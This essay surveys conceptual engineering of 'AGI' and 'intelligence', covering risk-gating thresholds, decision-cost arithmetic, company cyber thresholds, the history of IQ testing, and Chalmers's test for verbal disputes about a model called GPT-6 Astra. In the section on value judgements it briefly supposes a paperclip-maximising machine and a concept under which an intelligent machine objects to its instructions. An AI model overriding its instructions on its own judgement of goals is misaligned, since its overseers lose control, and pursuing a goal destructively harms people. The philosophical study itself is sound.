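This reply works only if people distinguish the concept from the test. Chollet's definition makes that fairly easy, because it describes a quantity that no existing benchmark fully captures. The psychometric definition makes it harder, because it equates a score of 100% with AGI. A critic who thinks a system with full marks still lacks something important can't use the definition to show that the test missed it, and can only reject the definition.

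## Redesigning the terms for safety and policy

Under the psychometric definition, a model that forgets its users' corrections between sessions falls short of AGI. Someone responsible for public safety has little reason to care about that shortfall if the model can help design a dangerous pathogen, because it is a problem as soon as it exists and its poor memory does little to make it safer. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that dangerous capabilities may appear before AGI, however AGI is defined.

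People who would redesign the terms for safety and policy hold that a term that triggers an action should cover whatever makes the action necessary, even if the resulting definition is far from what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence". Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames from 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

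### From purpose to measurement

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) applies conceptual engineering to a neighbouring term, "AI safety", starting from the purposes the concept should serve. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, explain how to get from a purpose to something measurable. They write about AI impact assessments, in which auditors check how a system affects people, and their main example is fairness.

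Auditors can choose from many statistical measures of fairness, but in virtually all cases it is mathematically impossible to optimise a system for all of them at once. Even if auditors publish every number, someone still has to decide whether the results are acceptable. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp would have auditors begin with the normative function of the concept of fairness, the job it ought to do, which may differ from the job it does now. Auditors would then choose the interpretation that does this job best in the setting at hand, break it into measurable parts, and justify the weight of each part.

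A bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan might measure its fairness by whether two groups receive loans at the same rate. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, equalising those rates could harm the disadvantaged group, because the bank then lent to people who could not repay, and defaulting left them worse off than a refusal would have. An auditor who thinks fairness should protect the worst-off therefore has reason to track false positives, meaning loans to people who can't repay them. In medical diagnosis, the more harmful error may well be the false negative, because the patient misses out on treatment. The auditor can therefore need different measures in the two settings while holding the same view of fairness.

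This method requires people to state what a term is for before they argue about tests, but they still have to choose that purpose themselves. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp expect the choice between interpretations to remain difficult in practice. As a fallback, they ask only that assessors disclose which interpretation they adopted and why. Jensen Huang did not do this when he announced in September that AGI had arrived.

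### Four functions of a definition of AGI

Aguilera Briones applies conceptual engineering to "AGI", asking what the concept would have to be like to serve each of four possible purposes. Adjudication means deciding whether a given system is AGI, in a way that independent evaluators can agree on and interested parties cannot manipulate. OpenAI's earlier contract with Microsoft required such a decision. Coordination only requires different groups to share a vocabulary, so the definition can be fairly vague. Forecasting needs a definition that supports calibrated predictions, which favours measurable trends even where they would make a poor public standard. Risk-gating means triggering protective action early, and it can reasonably tolerate false positives that adjudication cannot.

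Aguilera Briones chose adjudication, on the grounds that regulatory triggers, contractual rights and investment decisions depend on public yes-or-no verdicts. The paper then scores definitions on five criteria:

- **Operationalizability:** whether competent people can turn the definition into a test and agree on the result.
- **Generality:** whether it requires breadth across areas fixed in advance, or success in conditions the system was not prepared for.
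- **Explicitness on autonomy:** whether it states if a system must set its own goals. Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
- **Reference standard:** whether it specifies what the system has to match, such as which humans and at which tasks.
- **Procedural stability:** whether the same rule gives comparable results over time.

Each definition gets a high, partial or low mark on each criterion. Aguilera Briones does not add up the marks, because a total would hide the disagreements that the exercise is meant to expose. He reports separately on who controls each definition.

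| What the definition counts | Operational | General | Autonomy | Standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance (a composite of common claims) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic substitution (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Place in a grid of levels (Google DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
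| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position is that a shared definition is neither available nor desirable. It scores low on operationalizability, and the other criteria don't apply because it sets no threshold to assess.

The definition based on task performance does worst because whoever claims AGI can choose the tasks and the human comparison group after seeing the results. No definition gets full marks for stability. Chollet's loses marks because ARC Prize made the second version of its benchmark much harder than the first, so scores on the two are not directly comparable. ARC Prize had good reasons for the change and explained it publicly, but the change would have altered the meaning of any contract or regulation that referred to "the ARC-AGI score".

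Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, devised the criteria and did all the scoring, and says that agreement between raters is untested. Some of the scores look disputable. The psychometric definition gets "high" for operationalizability because it can use standardised human tests. But assessors judge many of its tasks by hand, and Aguilera Briones concedes that a test with a good record on people may measure something else in a machine. Chollet's definition gets "high" because of the ARC benchmarks, which are narrower than the definition, so a second rater who scored only the definition could fairly mark it lower. The weakness of the task-performance definition is therefore a safer finding than the tie at the top.

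A bigger limitation for safety is that every mark measures how well a definition serves adjudication. Some features that help with adjudication are faults in a definition used for risk-gating. An adjudicator should reject a definition of *general* intelligence that a narrow system can satisfy, but a regulator worried about cyberattacks wants a rule that covers a narrow system superb at breaking into computers. Stability also matters less for risk-gating. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which three academic and policy leaders prepared at the state governor's request, advises policymakers to make sure they can revise thresholds, and even replace the underlying measure, as technology changes. Aguilera Briones expects readers with other purposes to weigh the criteria differently, but did not rescore the definitions for those purposes.

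### The same evidence, two answers

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 15% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. Whether to act depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the capability is present, *M* the cost of a missed warning and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Acting is cheaper when

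*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies this formula to the more routine problem of helping security analysts decide which computer alerts to escalate.

If a missed warning is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold for issuing a warning is 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If declaring AGI would end a business partner's rights, and declaring it too early is four times as bad as declaring it too late, the threshold is 80%.

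| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Bar for action | Answer at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 4.8% | Yes |
| Equal | 50% | No |
| One quarter | 80% | No |

A safety office and a contract arbitrator could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same 15% estimate, and both be correct. They agree on the facts about the model, but if they both report their decision by saying whether the model "is AGI", they will appear to contradict each other.

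The result depends heavily on the assumed ratio of 20, which is hard to defend. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026), writing about a different dispute, argues that nobody can justify a cautious default without specifying the costs on both sides, and that an apparent asymmetry may only reflect which costs someone chose to count. In AI policy, the costs of acting too early are easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs that favour large companies over startups, barriers to open-source development, and forgone research, which nobody can count. In the example, acting at 15% is still justified if the ratio is cut from 20 to 10, but not if it falls below about 5.7.

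A critic could also object that this arithmetic is about when to act, not what a word means, and that everyone could use one definition of AGI and set their own threshold for acting on it. But the shared definition would have to pick out the right property, and breadth isn't what makes a model good at cyberattacks. A regulator who waits for evidence of AGI could miss a dangerous narrow model even with a very low threshold. A redesign for safety therefore has to choose the property first and then the threshold. In practice, rule-makers often combine the two, because the people who apply a rule usually have a test score or a quantity of computing power rather than a probability.

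### Terms built for a purpose

Several groups have introduced other terms instead of redefining "AGI", an approach Chalmers calls different-word engineering. Each term suits its makers' intended use.

"Transformative AI" began as a tool for deciding what to fund. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to know how large the effects of AI could be, compared with those of other causes a grantmaker might support. He defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed version covers three cases:

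- AI that could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition;
- AI that could do most of the world's full-time jobs, or jobs that earn over half its wages, at about the cost of human workers;
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

The term deliberately covers more than "AGI" does. An AI that greatly accelerated a few important sciences could qualify even if it lacked many human abilities, whether or not it was conscious. This breadth mattered because, as *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains, older terms such as "human-level AI" and "AGI" imply that most of our concern should go to systems that are human-like or very general.

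This definition suits a grantmaker like Open Philanthropy, which only needs to know whether a possibility is serious enough to prepare for. It is much less suitable as a legal trigger, because whether AI transforms society depends partly on how people use it, and people may not be sure that a transition is comparable to the industrial revolution until it is well under way. Karnofsky's detailed version helps by describing capabilities in two of its three cases, though he acknowledges that it still leaves plenty of room for judgement. The label is also a problem, because people call many lesser technologies "transformative". Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress how extreme a change it had in mind.

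Defining the category by its outcome causes more serious problems in a prohibition. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises proposals to ban "AGI" defined as whatever could lead to human extinction. A court can't wait for that outcome before applying the rule. The post recommends clear limits on earlier steps, like those in nuclear treaties.

Forecasters have used the term "high-level machine intelligence" for different standards. In a survey of AI researchers, Müller and Bostrom used it for a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace and colleagues set a much higher standard in a 2023 survey, in which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate for an even chance of reaching that standard was 2047, compared with 2116 for the "full automation of labour", the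 point at which machines could fully automate every occupation, whether or not employers had adopted them. These estimates are from before most of the systems this dispute is about, but the 69-year gap shows how much a forecast can depend on the question.

A technical name doesn't guarantee that people will use it with only one meaning. Sarma and colleagues had language models draft most of their report and then checked it themselves, but one passage still attaches Müller and Bostrom's wording to the results of Grace and colleagues' survey.

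Regulators need a term they can apply before any harm occurs. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). "General-purpose" is a much weaker condition than the "general" in AGI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), for example, uses "general-purpose AI" for systems that can perform, or adapt to, a wide range of tasks, without comparing them to humans.

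Sarma and colleagues see an advantage in thresholds based on inputs such as computing power, because a company can estimate how much it will use before training begins. The amount of computation doesn't define intelligence, however, and they point out that it doesn't determine what a model can do either. They add that companies can design models to stay under the limit, and that outsiders may be unable to check the figures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* mentions the number of users as another possible measure, and calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary.

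AI companies have written their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and these differ even for the same risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the companies' published policies on cyberattacks as they stood in July. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model would add expected harm on a severe scale. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold.

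Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as a common measure for misuse. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. With invented figures, 1,000 attempts at a 2% success rate and $1 million per success cause $20 million of harm. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the harm is $45 million, so AI has added $25 million. They then adjust for how the company releases the model. If restricted access leads to 40% as much added harm as public access, the figure falls to $10 million. The same model can therefore be above a risk threshold under one form of release and below it under another. This makes sense for a concept of risk but not for a concept of intelligence, because the form of release doesn't change how intelligent a model is.

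The inputs are still very uncertain. One estimate puts the annual global damage from cybercrime at about $500 billion, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues describe their parameter values as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons. For AI that automates AI research, they replace expected harm with a test of whether a model breaks the existing trend in the rate of progress.

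Other proposals target autonomy. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes legal limits on how much agency developers may build into systems. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects to reserving the term "agentic AI" for the top two levels of an autonomy scale, because agents one level down can already use tools and carry out multi-step plans. Such a definition might describe fully developed agents well but still exempt many of the systems that create the risk.

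### False alarms and competing terms

A term that favours caution will often be applied wrongly. An evaluator who acts whenever the probability is 15% will raise 17 false alarms for every three correct alarms, even if every decision is justified. If officials announce each time that dangerous AI has arrived, the public will reasonably conclude that they don't know what they are talking about, and might then ignore a later, correct warning.

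Sarma and colleagues have a related worry about "trip wires" that would automatically set off a policy response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. They think thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when a system crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They still recommend explicit triggers, but for reassessing plans rather than for a fixed response.

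Defenders of cautious terms can reply that applying a term need not trigger a drastic response. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets its thresholds low because the evidence is uncertain, but adds that crossing one may call for stronger risk management and need not stop development. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) sketches a set of tiers, the mildest of which would require quarterly assessments and reporting for a system that scores above 60% on a broad test of abilities and above 0.75 on an index of their stability. These figures are only templates. The milder the response, the less harm a false alarm does, and the easier it is to justify acting on weak evidence. But false alarms also damage credibility, which raises the amount of evidence needed to justify acting.

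The credibility objection is strong against using "AGI" as an early warning, because the claim that a model is AGI is false if the model turns out not to be. The objection is considerably weaker against a narrower term used only to call for a precaution, such as "needs further security tests", because testing a model can be the right decision even if the tests find nothing.

The other main objection is that different functions need different terms, so redesigning "AGI" for safety would make it unsuitable for other uses. Much of this is right. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. They would tie security measures mainly to the capability itself, and policies on jobs and retraining to observed economic effects, though governments would have to build the means to respond in advance. If both kinds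 of policy waited for "the arrival of AGI", at least one would probably come at the wrong time.

This is a reason to use several terms, and each can still be designed around its purpose. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp offer a test for dividing a concept, which is whether the division follows a difference in the world. Splitting justice into one kind for procedures whose names begin with A to M and another for the rest would be pointless because it follows no such difference. Separating what an AI system can do from what it has done to the economy passes easily, because economic effects can lag behind capabilities by decades. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across whole sectors took another two to four decades.

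Using more terms does make coordination harder. Anterola and colleagues warn that when companies use thresholds that can't be compared, one company can adopt a weaker threshold while claiming a similar commitment to safety, which puts pressure on its competitors to follow. They propose letting companies keep their own stricter rules above a common minimum, measured by a shared procedure. They consider this workable for automated AI research and, with large uncertainties, for cyberattacks, but not yet for biological weapons.

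## Redesigning the terms for social justice

Those who would redesign the two terms for social justice start from the harm done to people who fell short of a standard of intelligence. Such people have lost school places and, in the United States, the ability to have children, whereas a model that falls short of a capability threshold loses nothing. They argue that "intelligence" has long been used to rank people, and that to call something intelligent is to praise it. In their view, anyone who redesigns the concept is therefore responsible for its effects on people as well as its usefulness to science. They are applying Haslanger's question of what a concept should be, given our legitimate purposes, to the central word of AI research.

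### A word that describes and praises

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) classify intelligence as what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is a standard example. Someone who calls an act cruel reports that it knowingly caused suffering and also condemns it, whereas someone who calls it wrong only condemns it. Similarly, someone who calls people intelligent reports that they do certain things well and implies that those things are worth doing well.

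"Intelligent" is a term of praise, and this matters when someone has to decide what the concept covers. Speed at algebra, a memory for faces and a talent for calming angry customers are all abilities. A test designer who includes only algebra has judged which of them count as intelligence, and could not have settled that question by collecting more data.

Some psychologists have tried to avoid this judgement by using statistics to define intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this pattern *g*. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report two objections. The first is that factor analysis can show that a single common cause would explain the pattern, but other causal structures would produce the same scores. The second is that the approach is circular. In 1923 the psychologist E. G. Boring offered "what the tests test"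 as a working definition of intelligence, but this doesn't explain why those are the right tests. A psychologist can consistently reply that *g* is only shorthand for the correlation, which can still be useful for prediction, but this reply doesn't support treating *g* as a quality inside the person.

### Cave's history of intelligence

*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) describes how people have used the concept of intelligence to justify who holds power. Aristotle argued that those with more reason should rule those with less, and ranked men above women and thinkers above manual workers. The idea had little influence for most of the next two thousand years. Christian Europe valued piety over cleverness and justified power by divine or inherited right. The idea returned in the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted an alternative to hereditary rule and colonial powers wanted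 to justify conquest.

The word "intelligence" became common only with the eugenics movement. Francis Galton, who coined the term "eugenics", set out in 1869 to show that mental ability was hereditary and determined success in life. Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test to find children who needed special education, but American psychologists turned it into a scale for ranking everyone. Lewis Terman, who published the Stanford version in 1916, predicted that such tests would reveal large racial differences. The US Army tested 1.75 million people during the First World War, and in 1923 Carl Brigham used the results to argue for a racial hierarchy of intelligence. Brigham later admitted that his analysis was baseless, but by then it had contributed to stricter immigration laws.

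Cave doesn't think this history refutes the science. He takes no position on whether general intelligence is real, and he thinks it would be unrealistic to abandon the word "intelligence". But he worries that the history still affects how people think about AI, and he suggests five ways it might.

The first effect is that people in the field overrate intelligence. Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote in 2014 that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of intelligence. Yet Ian Deary, in an introduction to intelligence research, lists creativity, wisdom, leadership and altruism among the valuable things that intelligence tests don't measure. Another effect is exclusion. A US study found fewer women and African Americans in academic fields whose members emphasise "brilliance", including computer science.

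Cave's other three suggestions concern the hope that AI will solve environmental problems by mastering nature, and the fears that it will take professional jobs or dominate humanity. He suspects that all three stem partly from the old association of intelligence with status and control. For example, he suggests that affluent white men worry most about superintelligence because they have long justified their position by claiming superior intellect. He may be right about their motives, but superintelligence could still be dangerous. His doubts about the attention given to professional jobs date from 2020, before language models could do much professional work. The evidence on exclusion is stronger, but it concerns the prestige of brilliance, and the study does not test whether redefining a word would reduce it.

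### Value judgements in definitions of AGI

"AGI" combines a thick concept with a view about which technology is worth building, so Blili-Hamelin and colleagues expect every definition of it to contain value judgements. They sort existing definitions by the choices that each one makes. The main ones are these:

| Choice | Alternatives | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Valued outcomes | Paid work, or a wider range of things people value | Whose work counts |
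| Physical tasks | Required, or left out | The standing of mental and physical ability |
| Process | Human-like thinking, or results only | Which research gets money |
| Unit | One system alone, or a group | Whether AI should imitate a person or a society |
| Goals | Only achieving them, or also judging them | Whether machines may question their orders |
| Measurability | Required, or not | What happens to values that resist measurement |
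| Tasks | Language, or logic and mathematics, for example | Which weaknesses developers may ignore |
| Generality | Required, or not | Whether machines should be good at everything |

OpenAI's charter openly takes a position on the first of these choices. Its agreement with Microsoft reportedly went further, defining AGI as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recount in their 2025 paper on AGI as a research goal. Under that definition, giving excellent care to people who couldn't pay for it would not help a system qualify as AGI.

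Other writers are less open about the choices behind their definitions. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig announced in 2023 that the most important parts of AGI already existed, they acknowledged that language models were bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. They did not explain why these abilities were less important.

The choice with the largest consequences is whether intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so a machine that turned the world into paperclips could be extremely intelligent. *Unsocial Intelligence* raises the possibility of a concept that includes judgement about goals, so that an intelligent machine could object to its instructions. This concept may be a better ideal to build towards, but it would be a poor term for warning about dangerous machines.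 Regulators need a word that covers the paperclip machine, and this concept could exclude it for lacking judgement.

Some of the value judgements in the taxonomy are easier to establish than others. Google DeepMind left physical tasks out of its levels without explaining why, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat this as privileging the mental over the physical. But a laboratory might leave them out because robots lag behind software, without valuing manual work less. The argument about consequences is stronger, since a definition can affect which kinds of system get funded, whatever its makers intended.

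They also doubt that DeepMind's levels are as neutral a common language as they first appear. DeepMind wanted the levels to help people compare models, assess risks and measure progress, but the best vocabulary for one of these purposes may not be the best for another. DeepMind also rejected a rival test, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million, partly because the test might create safety risks. That reason is sensible, but it is a value judgement. In their 2025 paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that standards built around specific, stated risks could make such values visible.

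*Unsocial Intelligence* proposes a set of requirements rather than a finished definition. It draws on Attard-Frost, who treats intelligence as performance in a particular social setting and holds that this performance depends partly on who measures it and what they value. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that this approach may be harder to test and may make it harder to compare systems in different settings. They also argue that the social harms of a bad definition should affect how much evidence people demand before accepting one, and that the communities AI affects should have a say.

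Finally, they draw on a tradition dating back to the philosopher John Dewey that regards democracy as a form of intelligence. One example in this tradition is community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests, but the groups often admitted only one member per household, usually a man, and met when women were busy at home. As a result, the groups managed the forests less efficiently and less fairly. On this view, the groups were less intelligent than they could have been, regardless of how clever their members were.

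*Unsocial Intelligence* leaves open whether the term "AGI" is worth keeping. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) accepts that definitions of intelligence are value-laden but offers a new one. It concedes that "True Intelligence" is a term of praise, and claims neutrality only for the five architectural conditions behind it. Choosing those five as the mark of *true* intelligence is still a judgement about what is worth building, even if researchers might be able to check neutrally whether a system meets each condition.

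### Gatley's argument about schools

Gatley (2025), in *Education without intelligence*, applies the whole method to the concept of intelligence in education. She begins with how schools use the concept in England, where she used to teach. Many schools there give new pupils a general ability test, convert the results into predicted exam grades and share these with the pupils as targets. Her own schools also sent the predictions to universities. American colleges use the SAT, which she considers closely related to an intelligence test. She finds that these practices serve two functions, selection (choosing people for scarce places) and support (working out what help each student needs).

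She then sets a standard. An educational concept is defective if it harms students or harms society, even if it performs its function.

She then asks how well IQ performs the two functions. Defenders of the SAT argue that it reveals potential that unequal schooling would otherwise hide. But a report from North Carolina predicted that Black students would score 104 points lower than white students, after allowing for the other factors in its model. As for support, Swedish schools found in the first half of the twentieth century that they could not use IQ to identify which children would benefit from remedial classes, and began to look at each child's circumstances. Dyslexic children also need extra help, but dyslexia is unrelated to intelligence.

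She weighs this limited usefulness against the harms. Low scores can damage children's self-esteem and close off opportunities. Earlier uses of intelligence testing did far more damage. In the United States, 33 states passed laws allowing the sterilisation of people labelled "feeble-minded", and more than 60,000 people in mental institutions were sterilised.

Before giving up on the concept, Gatley considers three redesigns:

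- **Michael Hand** defines intelligence as an aptitude for activities that involve a lot of theory, such as planning, explaining and proving. Teachers would judge it by watching how pupils learn. Gatley objects that this lets in each teacher's prejudices.
- **Howard Gardner** replaces one intelligence with several, including linguistic, spatial and musical. But most of them correlate closely with general intelligence, so much the same children do well, and schools place less value on the exceptions, music and bodily skill.
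- **Catherine Malabou** treats intelligence as a process by which communities solve problems, not as a fixed trait of individuals. This removes the ranking, but teachers could no longer use the concept to select or support anyone.

Finally, Gatley argues that schools don't need the concept of intelligence, because they can use competence instead. Competence is how good someone is at a particular thing at a particular time, an idea she takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. If an ability test predicts low grades for a student who wants to study medicine, a teacher can only advise her to aim lower, but if the student does badly in a science test, the teacher can find out why and arrange help. Gatley concludes that educators should avoid saying "intelligent", much as they already avoid saying "stupid". She would rely on persuasion, since enforcing this through policy would be heavy-handed.

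The gap in SAT scores doesn't by itself show that the test is biased, because the test might accurately record the results of unequal schooling. The exams that Gatley prefers also reflect unequal schooling, perhaps more so, and rejection hurts whichever test it is based on. If she applied her standard to competence as strictly as she applies it to IQ, competence might fail too. She is more persuasive when she argues that a low mark in chemistry gives a student something to work on, while a low score for general ability does not.

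### What carries over to AI

Gatley makes no claims about "intelligence" outside education. Her first steps apply easily to AI, since anyone can list what the word is used for there and ask whether it serves those purposes well. Part of her case for competence also applies. A hospital choosing software to read scans needs to know how accurately it reads them, and learns nothing more from hearing that the software is intelligent.

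The step about harm needs more changes. In Gatley's argument, the main victims are the people who get low scores, and nothing in it suggests that a low score harms a model. In AI, the people at risk are bystanders, such as care workers whose skills a definition of AGI leaves out, or women put off computing by talk of brilliance. These harms are less direct than the harm to a child whose school tells her she isn't clever, and there is less evidence for them.

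Gatley's claim that competence makes intelligence redundant fails for research on learning. Chollet argues that a machine's competence alone is weak evidence of how it will handle something new. His concept of intelligence is close to Hand's, which also depends on how readily someone learns. Gatley objected to Hand's concept because teachers are prejudiced about pupils. That objection is much weaker when a machine is tested by a fixed procedure, though people still choose the tasks.

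Malabou's concept also works better for AI than for schools, because schools have to make decisions about individual pupils. AI developers often want to know what a group of models, or a model and its users, can do together.

### Do moral aims distort a scientific concept?

A scientist could object that a concept designed for its social effects will describe the world less accurately. *The 'Should' in Conceptual Engineering* (Simion, 2018) makes this objection more precise by comparing concepts to beliefs. An offer of a million dollars might be an excellent reason to believe that a bald man has hair, but it is the wrong kind of reason, because beliefs are supposed to represent the world. Simion thinks concepts are too. Suppose hunting laws treat all deer alike, so that excluding roe deer from the concept "deer" would protect them. The change would do some good, but biologists would lose a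 category that captures real similarities. Simion would therefore allow a revision only if there is good reason for it overall and we lose no knowledge by making it.

This rule permits much of what the social-justice camp wants. We lose no knowledge by separating people's scores from their worth, or by stating which abilities a definition of AGI leaves out. Simion thinks most concepts with bad social effects have those effects because they misdescribe the world. Redefining intelligence so that every group scored the same could break the rule, because it could hide the effects of unequal schooling from the people trying to remedy them.

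Gatley's proposal is a harder case. If *g* is a real quality, schools that stop using the concept give up some knowledge, but if it is an artefact of the tests, they give up very little. Under Simion's rule, the moral argument therefore depends partly on whether *g* is real, a scientific question that Cave leaves open. A more permissive rule would weigh the lost knowledge against the benefits, so Gatley's proposal could succeed even if *g* is real.

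Podosky, in *Ideology and normativity*, replies to Simion that conceptual engineering sometimes aims at a loss of knowledge, because thought and reality depend on each other. For instance, if sorting children into "bright" and "slow" helps to create the differences between them, a school that stopped sorting might make some true generalisations about them false, and improve as a result. This is a good reply where concepts shape the people they describe. It is less relevant to how efficiently a machine learns, because renaming that efficiency doesn't change it.

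Veit and Browning (2026) argue in *Two Kinds of Conceptual Engineering* that many such disputes arise because people want different things from one concept. Naturalist conceptual engineers judge a concept by scientific standards, such as explanatory power and measurability, while moral conceptual engineers judge it by values such as rights, wellbeing and justice. Both use the same method, but their results can conflict.

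Scientific and moral aims conflict over health. A purely biological concept of disease, based on dysfunction and reduced fitness, might be tidy, but people could use it to classify being gay as a disorder. Veit and Browning think the risk of such misuse is a good reason to withhold the label. A concept can also become less useful for scientific generalisations as it comes to express people's moral views better. For example, the philosopher Ian Hacking observed that "child abuse" began as the precisely defined "battered child syndrome" and grew to cover more and more kinds of mistreatment. One possible solution is to split the concept, as Christopher Boorse did when he used "disease" for the biological condition and "illness" for the one that involves a value judgement.

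The same concept of animal welfare can serve both science and ethics. Scientists need a concept that is measurable and fundamental, not just a stand-in for something else. Ethicists need one that picks out something morally important and shows which creatures have it. Physical health is easy to measure, but it seems to matter mainly because of how it makes animals feel, and even plants can be healthy. Natural behaviour is popular with the public but meets neither need well. Zoo visitors like to see monkeys on naturalistic islands, for example, although cage-style exhibits often give the monkeys more to climb. Veit and Browning find that the best candidates for both purposes are the balance of good and bad experiences and the satisfaction of preferences. Experiences matter morally and also affect behaviour and physiology.

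With "intelligence", the aims of social justice and science sometimes agree and sometimes diverge. In a 1979 study that Gatley cites, English children did better than Zambian children on a test with pen and paper, Zambian children did better when the test used wire, and neither group had an advantage with clay. The clay version is both fairer and better science because the children's familiarity with the material affects the results less. AI tests likewise improve on both counts when they don't depend on an arbitrary format. Once the tests are sound, though, the two aims diverge, much as they do over health. It is useful for researchers to know how efficiently a system learns, but they can't infer from that whether the system is worth building or whose abilities deserve respect.

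Separate terms would help here, as they did for Boorse. But Simion doubts that using different concepts in different contexts removes the conflict, because almost every context involves inquiry. A ministry that funds AI research, for example, needs to know which systems learn efficiently and which would help the people it serves. With two terms it could ask both questions clearly, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give each answer.

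## Splitting or retiring the terms

Boorse's separate words for disease and illness let doctors distinguish two questions that a single word had confused. Some philosophers and AI researchers would likewise split "AGI" and "intelligence" into separate terms, one for each use. Others would stop using the words, as Gatley proposes for "intelligence" in schools. In practice the two proposals overlap, because people who give up a word still need other terms to replace it.

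### Banning the word

William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on whether "going round" means passing to the north of it, then the east, south and west, or being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people distinguish these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what a word means, and he offers a test for whether a dispute is verbal.

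The two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence they still disagree about that is part of their original dispute. By Chalmers's rough test, a sentence is part of the dispute if agreeing on whether it is true would also lead them to agree on the original question. If they find such a sentence, the dispute has some substance. If they find none, it was almost certainly about the word. For example, two people arguing over whether a defendant is a murderer can drop "murderer" and still disagree over who held the knife. But if they are arguing over whether Pluto is a planet and already agree about its size and orbit, dropping "planet" leaves very little to disagree about.

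Disputes of the form "What is X?" allow a shortcut, which Chalmers calls the subscript gambit. Each definition gets its own numbered term, and nobody may use the bare word. Here are four definitions of AGI from earlier in this dispute, with what the evidence suggests about GPT-6 Astra:

| Term | Definition | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI₁ | Can do things nobody directly trained it to do | Very probably. It worked out the rules of unfamiliar games |
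| AGI₂ | Can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human | Unclear. It needed fewer actions than people, but the count leaves out its training |
| AGI₃ | Matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Doubtful. The AGI Society found no direct evaluation on several dimensions |
| AGI₄ | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Doubtful. It scored 72.6% at operating an ordinary computer |

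Suppose one person says that Astra is AGI, meaning AGI₁, and another denies it, meaning AGI₃. Under the ban, the first says instead that Astra can do things nobody directly trained it to do, and the second says that it falls short of a well-educated adult in some respects. Each accepts the other's claim. If they can find nothing else to disagree about, their dispute was verbal.

Now suppose both of them mean AGI₄. After the ban they still disagree over whether Astra could do most paid work better than people, and employers could help settle that by trying Astra. A dispute over the sentence "Astra is AGI" can therefore be verbal between one pair of people and substantive between another. Chalmers makes this point about verbal disputes in general. So it goes too far to dismiss the whole argument of September 2026 as semantics, or to treat it as a single factual question.

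The ban can extend to other words. If one subscript marks Astra on ARC Prize's standard harness and another marks Astra with OpenAI's memory features, everyone can agree on both scores. They may still disagree about which is more informative, but that depends on what they want to know. A customer who will use the memory features has good reason to prefer the higher score, which was achieved with them, while a researcher comparing models from different companies may prefer the score from the common harness.

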